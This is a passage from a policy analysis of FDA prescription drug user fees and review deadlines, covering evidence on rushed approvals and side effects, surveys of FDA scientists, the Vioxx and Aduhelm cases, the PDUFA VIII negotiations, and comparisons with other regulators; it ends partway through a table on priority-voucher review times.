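The researchers also checked whether the drugs approved in December differed from others. December drugs had not been under review for unusually long, and they were no more novel in their chemistry or in how they worked. Companies did not seem to time their applications for a lenient December review, which would have required a surge of standard applications in February and priority ones in June. These checks make the design better than the near-deadline comparisons at ruling out harder cases as an explanation, though reviewers might still postpone difficult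 drugs in ways the measures did not capture.

The side-effect data are weaker because doctors, patients and companies report only some reactions, and they report more for popular drugs, whether or not those drugs are riskier. The researchers checked their US results against survey data on how many people used each drug. The foreign approval dates are also less reliable, because the database sometimes gives the date a drug went on sale rather than the date of the regulator's decision. Some of the December surge abroad may therefore come from companies' launch plans.

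Cohen and colleagues estimate that rushed reviews cause between 1,400 and 9,000 deaths a year. They could not measure how many people the same drugs helped, and they say that if regulators are normally too cautious, a rushed review might do more good than harm. They suggest spreading approvals more evenly over the year, or giving some drugs approved in busy periods a second look before final clearance.

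These findings strengthen the case against PDUFA by making it more believable that hurried reviewers miss things. But they also show that regulators hurry even without a formal deadline, so abolishing PDUFA's goal dates would not end the problem. A goal date that depends on the day of submission may even help by spreading decisions over the year.

### Review speed and side effects

Deadlines could also harm patients by shortening reviews in general, whether or not a decision comes in the final weeks. *The risk we bear* (Olson 2008) counted the serious reactions reported to the FDA within two years of approval for 310 drugs approved from 1990 to 2001. There were 96,751, including 57,511 that led to hospitalization and 17,797 that ended in death, according to *Faster new drug review is linked to more adverse drug reactions*, a summary by AHRQ, the federal health research agency that helped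 fund the study.

In Olson's study, a review that was 10 months shorter was associated with 12% more serious reactions, 11% more hospitalizations and 11% more deaths. For an average drug in the sample, that is about 37 more reported reactions and six more deaths. The average review time fell from 31 months for drugs approved in 1990–1992 to under 17 months for those approved in 1996–2001. At the rate Olson found, a drop of that size would be associated with about 17% more serious reactions.

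Olson controlled for how many people used each drug, their age, sex and health, the drug's novelty and whether it was already on sale abroad. Once she also controlled for review speed, user fees had little association with adverse reactions. This is evidence against the idea that industry money made the FDA generally lenient, although the fees paid for much of the faster review.

Selection bias could push Olson's estimate in either direction. Reviewers take longer over drugs with troubling data, which would hide some of the harm from faster reviews. But the FDA also moves fastest on drugs for very sick patients, who have more reactions and die more often whatever they take. The study's controls for disease and novelty reduce this second bias but probably do not remove it.

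Grabowski and Wang studied nearly the same question as Olson in *An Analysis of the 1992 Prescription Drug User Fee Act*, using drugs introduced from 1992 to 2002. They found more serious side effects among more novel drugs, but no significant link with review time. Downing's result for reviews under 200 days also points in the opposite direction from Olson's, though it measures FDA actions over many years rather than reactions in the first two. The evidence that shorter reviews are generally more dangerous is therefore weaker than the evidence about approvals close to a deadline.

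### Withdrawal rates before and after the fees

Comparing all drugs approved before and after 1992 can avoid the problem of selection within a review. The total number of safety problems should rise if deadlines cause bad approvals, but stay the same if they only shift difficult drugs toward the goal date.

GAO's 2002 report found that companies had withdrawn 3.1% of the novel drugs approved from 1985 to 1992 for safety reasons, and 3.5% of those approved from 1993 to 2000. The difference is small, and safety problems had had less time to emerge in the second group. Within that group, the rate was 1.6% for drugs approved from 1993 to 1996 and 5.3% for those approved from 1997 to 2000. Because the second group included only nine withdrawals, PDUFA appears to have had no effect or a large one depending on the years chosen. Berndt and colleagues later found no significant difference in withdrawal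 rates between drugs approved before and after the fees began.

Counting boxed warnings along with withdrawals gives a larger sample and a less favorable result. Frank, Himmelstein and colleagues tested whether new boxed warnings and withdrawals had increased after PDUFA, in a study discussed in the consumer group Public Citizen's Worst Pills, Best Pills (2014). They found 26.7 new boxed warnings or withdrawals for every 100 drugs approved after the law, compared with 21.2 for every 100 approved before it, with up to 16 years of follow-up for each drug.

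PDUFA could explain the rise, but the FDA also became better at finding problems and more willing to warn about them. Doernberg, Wallach and colleagues note in *Postmarket Drug Safety−Related Actions* that in 2007 Congress gave the agency more power to monitor drugs on the market and to require new studies from companies. After 2007, a drug approved in 1999 was therefore monitored more closely than a drug approved in 1979 had been at the same age. Withdrawals are too rare for this comparison to be conclusive, and warnings, though common enough, depend heavily on the FDA's behavior.

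### Weighing earlier access against harm

Faster review may have caused some harm, but it also gave patients good drugs sooner. In *Cost-Benefit Analysis of the FDA*, Philipson, Berndt and colleagues (2008) tried to measure both effects for the first two user-fee agreements. Three of them had also worked on the 2004 estimate of how much PDUFA shortened approval times.

Earlier approval let companies sell their drugs sooner, which raised their profits by an estimated $7 billion to $11 billion. Patients gained between $7 billion and $20 billion, measured by how much the drugs were worth to buyers beyond the price. At $100,000 per life-year, the combined gain of $14 billion to $31 billion is equivalent to 140,000 to 310,000 life-years.

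To estimate the harm, they looked at drugs that companies submitted under the first two agreements and later withdrew for safety reasons. They put the loss at no more than 56,000 life-years, which they called an extreme upper bound. The benefits of PDUFA would then be at least two and a half times the harm.

That conclusion depends largely on how the researchers converted money into life-years. They inferred the benefit from sales rather than counting patients whom earlier drugs had saved, assuming that a drug is worth at least what buyers pay for it. That assumption is doubtful when insurers pay much of the price and doctors choose the product, and it would overstate the benefit if some popular drugs worked poorly. The conclusion also depends on valuing a year of life at $100,000. At $250,000, the low estimate of the benefit would equal the upper bound on the harm.

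The result also depends on Berndt and colleagues' very uncertain estimate of how much PDUFA sped up approvals. If the fees caused only half of that speedup, the benefit would be 70,000 to 155,000 life-years. Leaving out company profits as well would reduce it to between 35,000 and 100,000, and the lower part of that range is below the upper bound on the harm.

The estimate of harm is too high in one respect, because the FDA would have approved some of the withdrawn drugs even after a longer review, and other patients benefited from them. But it also omits drugs that stayed on the market with serious side effects, which makes it too low. In Downing's sample, boxed warnings outnumbered withdrawals by 20 to one. Cohen and colleagues put deaths from the side effects of all rushed drugs at 1,400 to 9,000 a year. At 9,000 deaths, the loss would exceed 56,000 life-years within a year if each victim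 lost more than about six years of life. At 1,400, it would take about four years if each lost ten. Those deaths come from calendar rushes, not from PDUFA, but the comparison suggests that counting only withdrawn drugs can miss most of the harm.

The user-fee program as a whole probably did more good than harm, because patients got every useful drug many months sooner, while the excess safety problems involved a small number of drugs. This estimate is much weaker evidence about the goal dates, because it covers extra reviewers and deadlines together. If the reviewers produced most of the speed, as Carpenter argued against Olson, the FDA could have kept most of the benefit with looser deadlines, but if the deadlines produced it, patients would have lost much of the benefit under looser ones.

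## Surveys, records and cases on industry influence

The evidence on why an official approved a drug, and whether its maker had pressured that official, comes from surveys of FDA staff, investigations of single drugs, and the minutes of the fee negotiations between the FDA and industry. Studies of withdrawals and warnings cannot show this because they measure what happened to drugs after approval.

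### The inspector general's survey

In late 2002, the health department's inspector general surveyed the FDA's drug reviewers at the request of the director of the agency's drug center. The anonymous questionnaire, on the center's internal network, was open to everyone from primary reviewers to division directors. Of an estimated 846 eligible people, 401 (47%) replied, according to the HHS Office of Inspector General's *FDA's Review Process for New Drug Applications* (2003).

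| Reviewers' answer | Share |
|---|---|
| Six months is too short for a priority review | 58% |
| Ten months is too short for a standard review | 25% |
| Felt pressure to approve a drug, or recommend approval, despite reservations | 18% |
| FDA allowed differing scientific opinions to a small extent or not at all | 21% |
| Confident in the FDA's decisions on whether drugs work | 78% |
| Confident in its decisions on whether drugs are safe | 64% |

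Critics usually quote the 18%. Public Citizen, for example, cited it while accusing the agency of sharing a "snug bed" with industry. But the figure does not show whether the pressure came from companies, managers, patients or the goal date. The inspector general reported it in a passage about workload, and most of the other findings concern time. Managers said that the goals discouraged them from consulting outside experts, because planning and holding a meeting took about two months. The share of newly approved novel drugs that had gone before an expert committee fell from 40% in 1998 to 21% in 2001. This fits Carpenter's later finding that reviewers under deadlines used such committees less.

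The inspector general also looked at how closely reviewers worked with companies. The drug center held 1,021 formal meetings with companies in fiscal year 2001, and 94% of responding reviewers said that early contact made reviews more effective. But reviewers who advised companies on their trials also later judged the results, and the inspector general warned that this dual role called for careful attention to boundaries.

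The main weakness of the survey is that 445 reviewers, more than half, did not answer. About 72 reported pressure to approve. If none of the nonrespondents had felt any, the true share would be 9%, and if all of them had, it would be 61%. Reviewers with a grievance had more reason to reply, but the inspector general acknowledged that others may not have replied because they doubted the survey's anonymity. The drug center's own survey in 2000 is a partial check because it used a random sample of 188 reviewers and 72% responded. A third of the respondents did not feel comfortable expressing a differing opinion.

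The 18% figure appeared in the body of the inspector general's report but not in its summary, which opened with reviewers' confidence in the agency. Two advocacy groups, the Union of Concerned Scientists and Public Employees for Environmental Responsibility (PEER), obtained the full results under the Freedom of Information Act and published them in late 2004 in *FDA Scientists Issued Early Warnings on Drug Approvals*. Their complaint about the report's emphasis was fair, but they also overstated the results. PEER wrote that 66% of respondents "lacked confidence" in the FDA's monitoring of drugs on the market, a figure that includes people who were somewhat confident.

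### The 2006 survey of FDA scientists

In 2006 the same two groups ran their own survey, mailing 38 questions to 5,918 scientists across the whole FDA, including those who worked on food, medical devices and animal drugs. Only 997 replied, or 17%, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists (2006). Of those who replied, 60% knew of cases in which commercial interests had inappropriately induced, or tried to induce, the FDA to change a decision.

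The groups asked the same kind of question about other outsiders. The raw counts in Union of Concerned Scientists' *2006 UCS and PEER Survey of U.S. Food and Drug Administration Scientists* (2006) give the following shares, leaving out people who answered "not applicable":

| Who interfered | Knew of any cases | Knew of "some" or "many" |
|---|---|---|
| Political appointees at the FDA or health department | 61% | 34% |
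| Commercial interests | 60% | 32% |
| Members of Congress | 54% | 25% |
| Advocacy groups and other non-governmental interests | 50% | 22% |
| Political appointees elsewhere in government | 47% | 21% |

Respondents reported interference by political appointees about as often as interference by companies, and interference by members of Congress slightly less often. The question about companies counted failed attempts to change a decision, while the question about politicians did not mention them. Many respondents could have had the same few notorious cases in mind.

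A question about personal experience is more informative. In the survey, 145 people said someone had told them, for non-scientific reasons, to leave out or change technical information or conclusions in an FDA document. They were 18% of those to whom the question applied, but only 2.5% of everyone who received the survey. The FDA called the survey unscientific and its questions leading. The groups that ran it repeated it some years later, and the agency's chief scientist again pointed to a low response rate, according to GBH's *FDA scientists feel a little better about where they work* (2012).

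These surveys are good evidence that a substantial number of FDA scientists felt pressure, but poor evidence that user fees caused it, because nobody asked the same questions before 1992 or compared staff whose work depended on fees with other staff.

### Vioxx

Merck's painkiller Vioxx became the best-known drug safety failure of the fee era.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| November 1998 | Merck applies for approval and gets a priority review |
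| May 1999 | The FDA approves Vioxx, about six months later |
| June 2000 | Merck gives the FDA a trial of about 8,000 patients, in which 0.4% of those on Vioxx and 0.1% of those on an older painkiller had heart attacks |
| February 2001 | The FDA's outside experts discuss the trial |
| April 2002 | The heart findings go on the drug's label |
| September 2004 | Merck withdraws Vioxx after another trial shows about twice the risk of heart attacks and strokes compared with a placebo |
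| November 2004 | The Senate Finance Committee holds a hearing |

At the hearing, David Graham, a scientist in the FDA's drug safety office, estimated that Vioxx had caused between 88,000 and 139,000 extra heart attacks and sudden cardiac deaths in the United States. He said managers had pressed him to soften his conclusions, and that the office that approved drugs was slow to admit mistakes because it also decided whether to act against those drugs later. Sandra Kweder, a senior official in the approving office, answered that the original application had covered about 5,000 patients on Vioxx and had shown no increase in heart attacks or strokes.

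The FDA approved Vioxx within days of the six-month goal date, so it is the kind of drug that Carpenter counted as near-deadline in his studies. But a few more months of reviewing the same data would probably not have shown whether Vioxx raised the risk. An FDA medical reviewer wrote in 1999 that answering this would take a larger database, and results from Merck's larger trial did not come out until the following year.

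The 22 months between that trial's arrival and the new label are harder to defend. Merck argued that the older painkiller had protected patients' hearts, which was possible, and the FDA could not yet order label changes, so it had to negotiate them. GAO also reported in 2006 that the FDA lacked a clear and effective process for deciding what to do about safety problems after approval, and that its safety office could recommend action but not take it.

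User fees contributed to that weakness because, until October 2002, the FDA could not spend them on monitoring drugs already on the market. Fees therefore helped pay for the quick approval of Vioxx but not for monitoring it afterward. Merck's conduct is a separate explanation. In 2011 the company agreed to plead guilty to promoting Vioxx for rheumatoid arthritis before the FDA had approved that use, and to pay $950 million in criminal and civil penalties.

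### Aduhelm

The Alzheimer's drug Aduhelm is stronger evidence of undue closeness. In March 2019 its maker, Biogen, stopped two large trials because an interim analysis predicted they would fail. With more data, one trial showed a slightly slower decline in patients on the high dose and the other showed no benefit. FDA officials then worked with Biogen to interpret the results, and Biogen completed its application in July 2020. That November, the FDA asked its outside experts whether the favorable trial could serve as the main evidence that the drug worked. Ten voted no, one was uncertain and none voted yes.

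The FDA's original goal date for deciding on Biogen's drug Aduhelm was March 7, 2021. The agency extended it by three months after Biogen sent more data, and approved the drug on June 7, the day of the new deadline. It used accelerated approval, reasoning that the drug removed amyloid plaques from the brain and that this was reasonably likely to help patients. Three of the FDA's outside experts resigned in protest.

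In a December 2022 report, staff of two House committees called the FDA's review of Biogen's Alzheimer's drug "rife with irregularities." They counted at least 115 meetings, calls and substantive email exchanges between the agency and Biogen in the year to July 2020, and found that the FDA had not properly recorded them all. FDA staff and Biogen had also written a joint briefing document for the outside experts. The agency had considered ordinary approval for nine months, then switched to the accelerated route after about three weeks of review. The first label covered everyone with Alzheimer's disease, although the trials had enrolled only people at an early stage. The FDA replied that it had based the decision on science, that frequent contact with companies was part of its job, and that an internal review had found its dealings with Biogen appropriate.

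The application fee cannot explain the approval, since Biogen owed it either way. The goal date does not explain it well either, because a refusal on June 7 would also have met the goal. The deadline may have affected how the FDA approved the drug, because officials who favored approval had to find a legal basis in the last weeks. The user-fee agreement makes close collaboration more normal by committing the FDA to frequent meetings with companies, but the FDA's contact with Biogen went far beyond what the agreement requires.

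Patient demand is a better explanation for Aduhelm's approval. The FDA had not approved a new Alzheimer's drug since 2003, and a leading patient organization campaigned for Aduhelm, so the case fits Carpenter's theory that organized demand speeds approval. Some senior officials also believed the theory that plaques cause the disease. In April 2022 Medicare, the federal insurance program for older people, limited coverage to patients in clinical trials. Biogen, which had first priced the drug at $56,000 a year, gave it up in 2024.

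### Who negotiates and who is consulted

Industry also has more open influence through the fee negotiations. When talks on the next agreement (PDUFA VIII) opened on November 4, 2025, 11 FDA officials met 16 industry representatives, according to minutes from the FDA (2025). The 16 came from three trade associations, BIO, PhRMA (which represents large drugmakers) and the Consumer Healthcare Products Association, and eight of them worked for companies such as Pfizer, Amgen and Eli Lilly. The two sides agreed to meet twice a week, and smaller groups negotiated money, manufacturing and safety separately.

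Patient and consumer groups had no seats in the negotiations. The FDA consulted them seven times and passed a summary of their views to industry. In February 2026, it reported their concern that staff cuts, leaders' involvement in reviews and wider use of fast-track programs were eroding trust in the agency's standards (FDA, 2026). When the FDA presented the proposed deal on April 20, the groups objected that it had no measures of whether fees were producing faster and safer drugs, according to FDA minutes. They also criticized the exclusion of independent researchers from meetings between the agency and industry about safety monitoring. A month later, after negotiations had closed, the groups asked to see the changes the FDA would seek in the law. The agency agreed only to consider this, because publishing them would break with past practice.

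Industry did not win everything, as these items show:

| Item | Opening positions | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Early trials abroad | FDA wanted higher fees, and industry objected | Half-price application for drugs first tested in the US |
| First common use for a rare-disease drug | FDA wanted a new fee, and industry objected | Half an application fee |
| Small-business waiver | FDA wanted it for US companies only, and industry questioned how to define them | US companies only |
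| Faster review of requests to begin human trials | Industry wanted it | FDA refused to discuss it |
| Lower limits on the FDA's cash reserve | Industry wanted 9 to 11 weeks of spending | FDA refused to go below 10 to 12 |
| Money set aside for staff | Industry wanted it spent only on hiring and retention | FDA agreed |

The reserve and staffing items come from RAPS's account of the March meetings. Industry also obtained more detailed reports on how the FDA spends the fees and, according to BIO's *What's New in PDUFA VIII* (2026), smaller yearly increases. Hobbs (2026), in *Watchdog Wednesday*, described the result as the first user-fee deal in thirty years to be shorter and cheaper than the one before it, with less hiring.

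In these minutes the two sides negotiate over money, meetings and staffing, but not over particular drugs or how much evidence a drug needs. This is evidence against the simplest account of capture, in which companies buy lower standards directly. But the companies help decide which tasks get money and deadlines, while the groups that wanted goals for patients' health could only ask for them.

### How a charge for foreign trials became a discount

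Before the negotiations began, Commissioner Makary suggested that a company whose first human trial was not in the United States "should pay a higher user fee," according to BioSpace's *Makary Eyes ‘America-First’ User Fee Structure as Renewal Negotiations Approach*. On November 6, 2025, the FDA turned this into a proposal that would lower application fees for companies that ran those trials in the United States, raise them for companies that ran the trials abroad, and charge the latter yearly fees while they were still testing the drug, according to Fierce Biotech's *FDA floats user fee cuts for early-stage US trials*.

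Industry representatives said they shared the aim but that companies went abroad because trials there were quicker and cheaper to start. On January 15 they quoted a complaint in a 2018 Senate report that fee negotiations presumed Congress would adopt policy changes already agreed between the FDA and industry, according to the FDA (2026). That complaint usually comes from critics of industry. Two weeks later the two sides declared an impasse over charging any fee before a company applied for approval, according to minutes from the FDA (2026).

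In February the FDA dropped the fees during testing but kept a large gap between the two application fees. Industry asked whether a gap that size would be a tax rather than a user fee, since a user fee is supposed to pay for a service and reviewing a drug costs the FDA as much when the first trial was in the United States as when it was abroad. On February 26 industry called the proposed threefold difference "excessively punitive" and offered half the normal fee for drugs first tested in the United States, according to the FDA (2026). On March 5 the FDA accepted a discount with no penalty but refused industry's request to speed up its own review of trial plans (minutes from the FDA (2026)). BioCentury's *Industry shifts FDA from punitive to reward-based America First PDUFA policy* (2026) put the original penalty at $10 million and the final discount at $2 million.

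The discount will probably have little effect for years. It covers only applications that include a US trial begun on or after October 1, 2027. Most drugs take more than five years to go from first human trial to application, so few would qualify before the agreement ends in 2032. Saving about $2 million at the end is also a weak reason to choose a slower or costlier site at the start. The American Action Forum (2026), a center-right research group, similarly argued that the provision shows a preference for American trials without addressing why companies leave.

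The discount would also raise fees for other applicants if the present formula continued, because the FDA sets its fees to raise a fixed total. Suppose that half of about 66 applications qualified. To raise the same $304 million, the FDA would have to charge about $6.1 million for a full application instead of $4.6 million, and $3.1 million for a discounted one. Companies with foreign trials would then still pay a penalty, though a much smaller one than the FDA first sought.

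The episode complicates both sides of the argument over capture. Industry forced the agency to retreat, but the government had used a program for funding drug review to pursue industrial policy. Similarly, the draft agreement on generic drug fees would raise the surcharge that foreign factories pay, on top of the domestic factory fee, from $15,000 to $25,000 (Holland & Knight, 2026). That increase is at least linked to the FDA's costs, because it would help pay for overseas inspections.

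### Calls to cut or end the fees

Robert F. Kennedy Jr., now the health secretary, wrote in 2024 that user fees put officials' "purse strings in the hands of the pharmaceutical industry" and made it harder for small firms to compete. Robert Califf, who ran the FDA under Presidents Obama and Biden, said in 2022 that he wished taxpayers paid for all of the agency's work. Roll Call's *Targeting FDA user fees would leave agency gutted, experts say* (2025) reports both views.

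Defenders answer that companies pay for a review, not an approval. This is true of each application, but it doesn't address the FDA's need to renew the whole program every five years. Defenders also argue that companies gain from a regulator the public trusts. In November 2025 hundreds of industry leaders wrote to Makary to ask for a predictable agency, citing a survey in which 82% of biopharma respondents worried about its ability to function. These leaders wanted an FDA that works, but a predictable agency need not be a strict one, and companies also press for more approvals. For example, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce complains in *U.S. Chamber Comments on FDA's PDUFA VIII Reauthorization Process* (2026) that the FDA turns down too many applications that it later approves.

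The third defense is that money from Congress also brings political pressure. The 2006 survey supports this, since more than half of the scientists to whom the question applied knew of members of Congress interfering in FDA decisions. But Congress and the administration can already pressure the agency, even though companies pay most of the cost of drug review. Tax funding would remove fees as a source of industry influence but might increase political influence.

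The practical obstacle to replacing user fees with tax money is the cost. In fiscal year 2025 the FDA spent $1.360 billion in prescription drug fees, so Congress would have had to raise the agency's $3.522 billion appropriation by 39% to replace them. Replacing every FDA fee would cost far more. The administration's request for fiscal year 2027 includes $3.3 billion in tax money and $3.9 billion in fees (Eglovitch 2026, *FDA budget proposal*). Mark McClellan, a former FDA commissioner, told Roll Call that it would be hard to get Congress to agree to the extra money and that approvals would be slower without it. Howard Sklamberg, a former FDA official, doubted that taxpayers should pay for reviews that can earn a company billions of dollars.

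Kennedy's own administration has moved toward relying more on fees. Its budget request for fiscal year 2026 proposed cutting the FDA's tax funding by 11.4% and raising fees by 4%, and the law Congress passed relied on fees for nearly 51% of the agency's funding, a record, according to Nelson Mullins' *FDA's Budget Proposals Seek to Increase User Fees, Advance MAHA Agenda*. The proposed PDUFA VIII agreement would cut prescription drug fees by about 3%, but nobody has proposed tax money to make up the difference. After the November 2026 elections gave Democrats control of Congress, Hobbs expected them to defend normal procedure at the FDA more firmly, provided the industry could help get the renewal passed.

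Congress could also keep the fees but write the deadlines and spending rules itself, add goals for safety monitoring, and give patient groups seats in the negotiations. This would cost taxpayers little and address the kind of influence documented in the minutes. However, companies agreed to pay in 1992 because they had a say in how the money would be spent, and they would probably fight a fee that gave them no say.

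## Other agencies, emergency reviews and interruptions

The FDA got fees, deadlines and extra staff together, while other regulators have combined the three in different ways. A few agencies, including the FDA, have also had to review much faster than usual, or keep working with fewer people and no new money.

### Five drug agencies compared

Drug agencies in most rich countries now depend heavily on industry fees. Maryanne Demasi's 2022 investigation for the *BMJ* collected the share of each agency's budget that came from companies. *Japan's PMDA had shortest review times for new drugs* (Al-Faruque, 2025) gives median times from application to approval in 2024, which the Centre for Innovation in Regulatory Science, a London research group, calculates every year. The last column shows how long companies typically waited to apply to each agency after first applying somewhere else.

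| Agency | Budget from industry | Standard clock | Approval time (days) | Delay before applying (days) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | 85% | 12 months, including the company's time | 290 | 727 |
| United States | 65% | 10 months after a 60-day filing period | 356 | 0 |
| Canada | 51% | 300 days | 363 | 262 |
| Australia | 96% | 255 working days | 369 | 219 |
| European Union | 89% | 210 days, excluding the company's time | 430 | 49 |

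These figures show no link between dependence on fees and speed. Reviews took almost the same time in Australia and Canada, although Australia's agency got nearly all its money from industry and Canada's got half. Five agencies are too few to settle the question, but if industry funding reliably sped up reviews, the figures should show some sign of it.

The Australian and Canadian agencies also lose a quarter of their evaluation fee when they miss a review deadline. The FDA loses nothing directly, but it was about as fast as either. On Carpenter's theory, a larger penalty could also tempt an agency to approve doubtful drugs near the deadline, and approval times would not show whether this happened.

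Japan's drug agency ranked first for review speed, but it typically received a new drug two years after another agency had, so its reviewers could often draw on foreign decisions and on reports of side effects from patients abroad. Including this delay, a new drug reached approval in Japan nearly three years after the first application anywhere, compared with about one year in the United States. The delay in applying had grown to 807 days by 2025, according to Swissmedic's *CIRS study on authorisation times for human medicinal products* (2026).

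### Europe's clock and Japan's reform

The European Medicines Agency (EMA), which reviews drugs for the whole European Union, has worked to a 210-day limit set by EU law since it opened in 1995. The clock stops whenever the agency is waiting for a company to answer its questions, and the European Commission still has to make the formal decision after the EMA recommends a drug.

Those pauses explain most of the difference in approval times between Europe and the United States. For drugs approved from 2019 to 2021, *An Evaluation of the Swissmedic Regulatory Framework for New Active Substances* found a median of 428 days in Europe and 244 at the FDA, a difference of six months. Scientific assessment took 218 days in Europe and 184 at the FDA, a difference of about five weeks. The Commission's decision took another 57 days, and the time companies spent answering questions probably accounted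 for most of the rest. All 107 European applications went through more than one cycle of assessment, compared with 14 of 149 at the FDA.

In 2012, Downing and colleagues compared review times for novel drugs approved from 2001 to 2010. The median total review took 322 days at the FDA, 366 at the EMA and 393 in Canada. *Comparison of drug approvals of the FDA and EMA* found that the FDA usually approved a drug first, on average 90 to 100 days before the EMA. Part of that lead came from companies applying in the United States first.

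The EMA has become slower since then. Its median approval time was 430 days in 2024 and 448 in 2025, although the legal limit did not change. The mix of drugs may have changed. The limit also excludes the time companies take to answer the agency's questions, so the agency can meet it even when slow answers make patients wait longer.

Japan's median review of a standard new drug took about 22 months in fiscal year 2008. By then the government had begun a plan to hire 236 more reviewers, largely with higher fees, and review staff doubled from about 200 in 2007 to about 400 in 2011. The median fell to under 12 months by 2011. Japan's agency was once the slowest of the three big agencies, but by 2016 it had been the fastest for three years running, according to Clarivate. The timing fits the queueing model. But Japan also set targets for review times in the same years, so the effects of staff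 and deadlines are no easier to separate there than in the United States.

Canada's experience suggests that the money for faster reviews need not come from industry. In 2003 the Canadian government committed $190 million of tax money over five years to speed up reviews. In 2004 its agency took more than 900 days to approve a typical new drug, while the FDA took about 400, according to RAPS (2015). Much of the backlog was gone by the time the government raised its outdated fees in 2011.

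Agencies can also save time by sharing the work. Under Project Orbis, led by the FDA, several agencies review the same cancer drug at once. Switzerland took 321 days on these applications in 2025, compared with 413 days on new drugs as a whole. Cancer drugs often get faster reviews anyway, so sharing explains only part of the difference.

### A backlog of generic drugs

A generic drug is a copy of a medicine that has lost its patent protection. Its maker mainly has to show that the copy is equivalent, which makes review simpler, but far more companies apply. By 2012 the FDA was taking about 31 months to approve one, and 2,866 applications were waiting when it began collecting fees for generic drugs that October. That backlog equaled almost three years of new applications, which were arriving at a rate of roughly 1,000 a year. The first fee agreement raised about $300 million a year to speed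 up review and, in the FDA's description, make it more predictable.

Under the agreement, the FDA promised a first decision on 90% of the backlog by September 2017. New applications had no deadline for the first two years. The goal then rose in steps, from 60% within 15 months for applications submitted in fiscal year 2015 to 90% within 10 months for those submitted in 2017.

The FDA reached its backlog goal more than a year early. For new applications, GAO found in 2017 that the first round of review averaged 26 months for those submitted in fiscal year 2013, when there were fees but no deadline, and about 14 months for those submitted in 2015, the first year with a deadline. The deadline doesn't account for the whole improvement, because the 2013 applications had to compete with thousands of older ones and many of the new reviewers were still in training.

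GAO also found that the FDA had $174 million in unspent generic drug fees at the end of fiscal year 2016. By then, fees supplied 76% of the program's spending, up from 45% in 2013. An agency can collect fees much faster than it can recruit and train reviewers, which can take years.

### Reactors and the hourly bill

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses nuclear reactors. Since 1991, Congress has required it to recover most of its budget, now roughly 85%, from the companies it regulates. The NRC bills applicants more than $300 for each hour of review and collects the rest in annual fees from licensees.

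For decades these fees did not produce fast reviews. The application to build and run two new reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia took almost four years, from March 2008 to February 2012. The NRC set its own schedules but paid no penalty for missing them, and a longer review meant a larger bill for the applicant. The commission had no financial reason to hurry or to delay, because Congress fixed the total it could collect and higher hourly bills reduced the annual fees.

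In May 2025 President Trump ordered the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to finish rules by November 2026 that set fixed deadlines for its reviews. The NRC would have to decide within 18 months on an application to build and operate a new reactor, and within a year on an application to keep running an existing one. It could pause a deadline only if the applicant failed to do its part. The order enforced the deadlines by capping the hourly fees the NRC could recover, so a late review would cost the agency money. It also told the NRC to cut staff, though the offices that license new reactors could grow.

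One early case suggests that the NRC can work faster. In December 2025 its staff finished the safety review for TerraPower's planned reactor in Wyoming, about 18 months after accepting the application and nine months ahead of the original schedule. But TerraPower had applied more than a year before the order and had discussed its design with the staff for years before that. The review was also only for a construction permit, and TerraPower needs a separate license to operate the reactor. A single favored project is also weak evidence that a smaller agency could review a dozen applications at once in 18 months.

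Deadlines without enough staff can also fail, as the FDA's 180-day limit did before user fees.

### A vaccine in three weeks

On November 20, 2020, Pfizer and BioNTech asked the FDA to authorize their COVID-19 vaccine. The FDA authorized it 21 days later, on December 11. An ordinary priority review of a new vaccine takes about eight months.

Much of the review had happened before November 20. The companies had been sending the FDA animal, manufacturing and early trial data for months. In June the agency had published what it wanted to see, including at least 50% effectiveness, and in October it asked for a median of two months of follow-up after the final dose. The trial was therefore designed to answer questions the reviewers had already chosen. The EMA went further and began a formal rolling review on October 6, reading each batch of data as it arrived.

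Companies and regulators also overlapped steps that they would normally take one at a time. The US government agreed in July to buy 100 million doses for $1.95 billion if the vaccine worked, so Pfizer could prepare to manufacture it before anyone knew the result. FDA staff worked through nights, weekends and the Thanksgiving holiday. The agency still held a public meeting on December 10, where outside experts voted 17 to 4 in favor, with one abstention.

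The legal standard was also lower. Emergency authorization requires only that a product "may be effective" and that its known and potential benefits outweigh its risks, whereas ordinary approval requires substantial evidence of effectiveness. The vaccine's evidence was much stronger than the emergency standard requires and clearer than reviewers get for most drugs, which made the decision easier. In its trial of about 44,000 people, 162 in the placebo group had caught COVID-19, compared with eight in the vaccine group.

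In March 2020 the FDA had used the same legal route to authorize the malaria drug hydroxychloroquine for hospital patients with COVID-19, on very little evidence. It withdrew the authorization in June after concluding that the drug was unlikely to work. The FDA also authorized the vaccine quickly, but it had data from a large trial.

Full approval of the vaccine took longer. Pfizer completed its application in May 2021, and the FDA approved it 97 days later, about half the time a priority review would have allowed. By then, monitoring had found a rare inflammation of the heart, mostly in young men, that the trial had been too small to detect. Fast approval depended on close monitoring afterward, as it had in Britain in the 1970s.

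Other work suffered during the pandemic. In May 2020 the FDA warned companies that it might not keep up its usual review performance indefinitely because so many of its staff were working on COVID-19. Travel limits did more visible harm. GAO counted three foreign factory inspections between March and October 2020, against more than 600 in the same months of each of the two previous years. In November 2020, four days before Pfizer applied for emergency authorization of its vaccine, the FDA missed its goal date for a Bristol Myers Squibb cancer treatment because inspectors could not visit a factory in Texas, a delay that extra reviewers could not have prevented.

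### The national priority vouchers

In June 2025 the FDA tried to bring similar speed to ordinary drugs by announcing a voucher that would cut the review of a chosen drug to one or two months. A drug could qualify by addressing a health crisis or a large unmet need, by being an innovative breakthrough, or by serving the economic aims of lower prices and manufacturing in the United States (FDA's *Commissioner's National Priority Voucher (CNPV) Pilot Program*).

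The target covered only the last stage of the work. Companies were to send manufacturing data and proposed labels about 60 days ahead, and the FDA would then do a shortened check for completeness, according to FDA's *FAQs*. Even if the FDA met its target, its staff would be handling parts of an application for three and a half to five months. Staff who read data early will also have wasted that work if the main trial then fails, as BioCentury's *Makary's priority pathway charts new territory linking regulatory decisions to national security* pointed out.

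Officials counted the time in the most flattering way. They started from the day the FDA accepted an application for review and compared the result with an average for all new drugs. *RFK Jr.'s Muddled Claims on Drug Approval Speed* (2026), by the fact-checking group FactCheck.org, counted from submission:

| Product | What the FDA approved | Days, as officials counted | Days from submission |
|---|---|---|---|
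| Hernexeos | Wider use of a lung cancer drug | 44 | 104 |
| Tec-Dara | Combination of two approved blood cancer drugs | 55 | 90 |
| Foundayo | New obesity pill | 50 | 71 |

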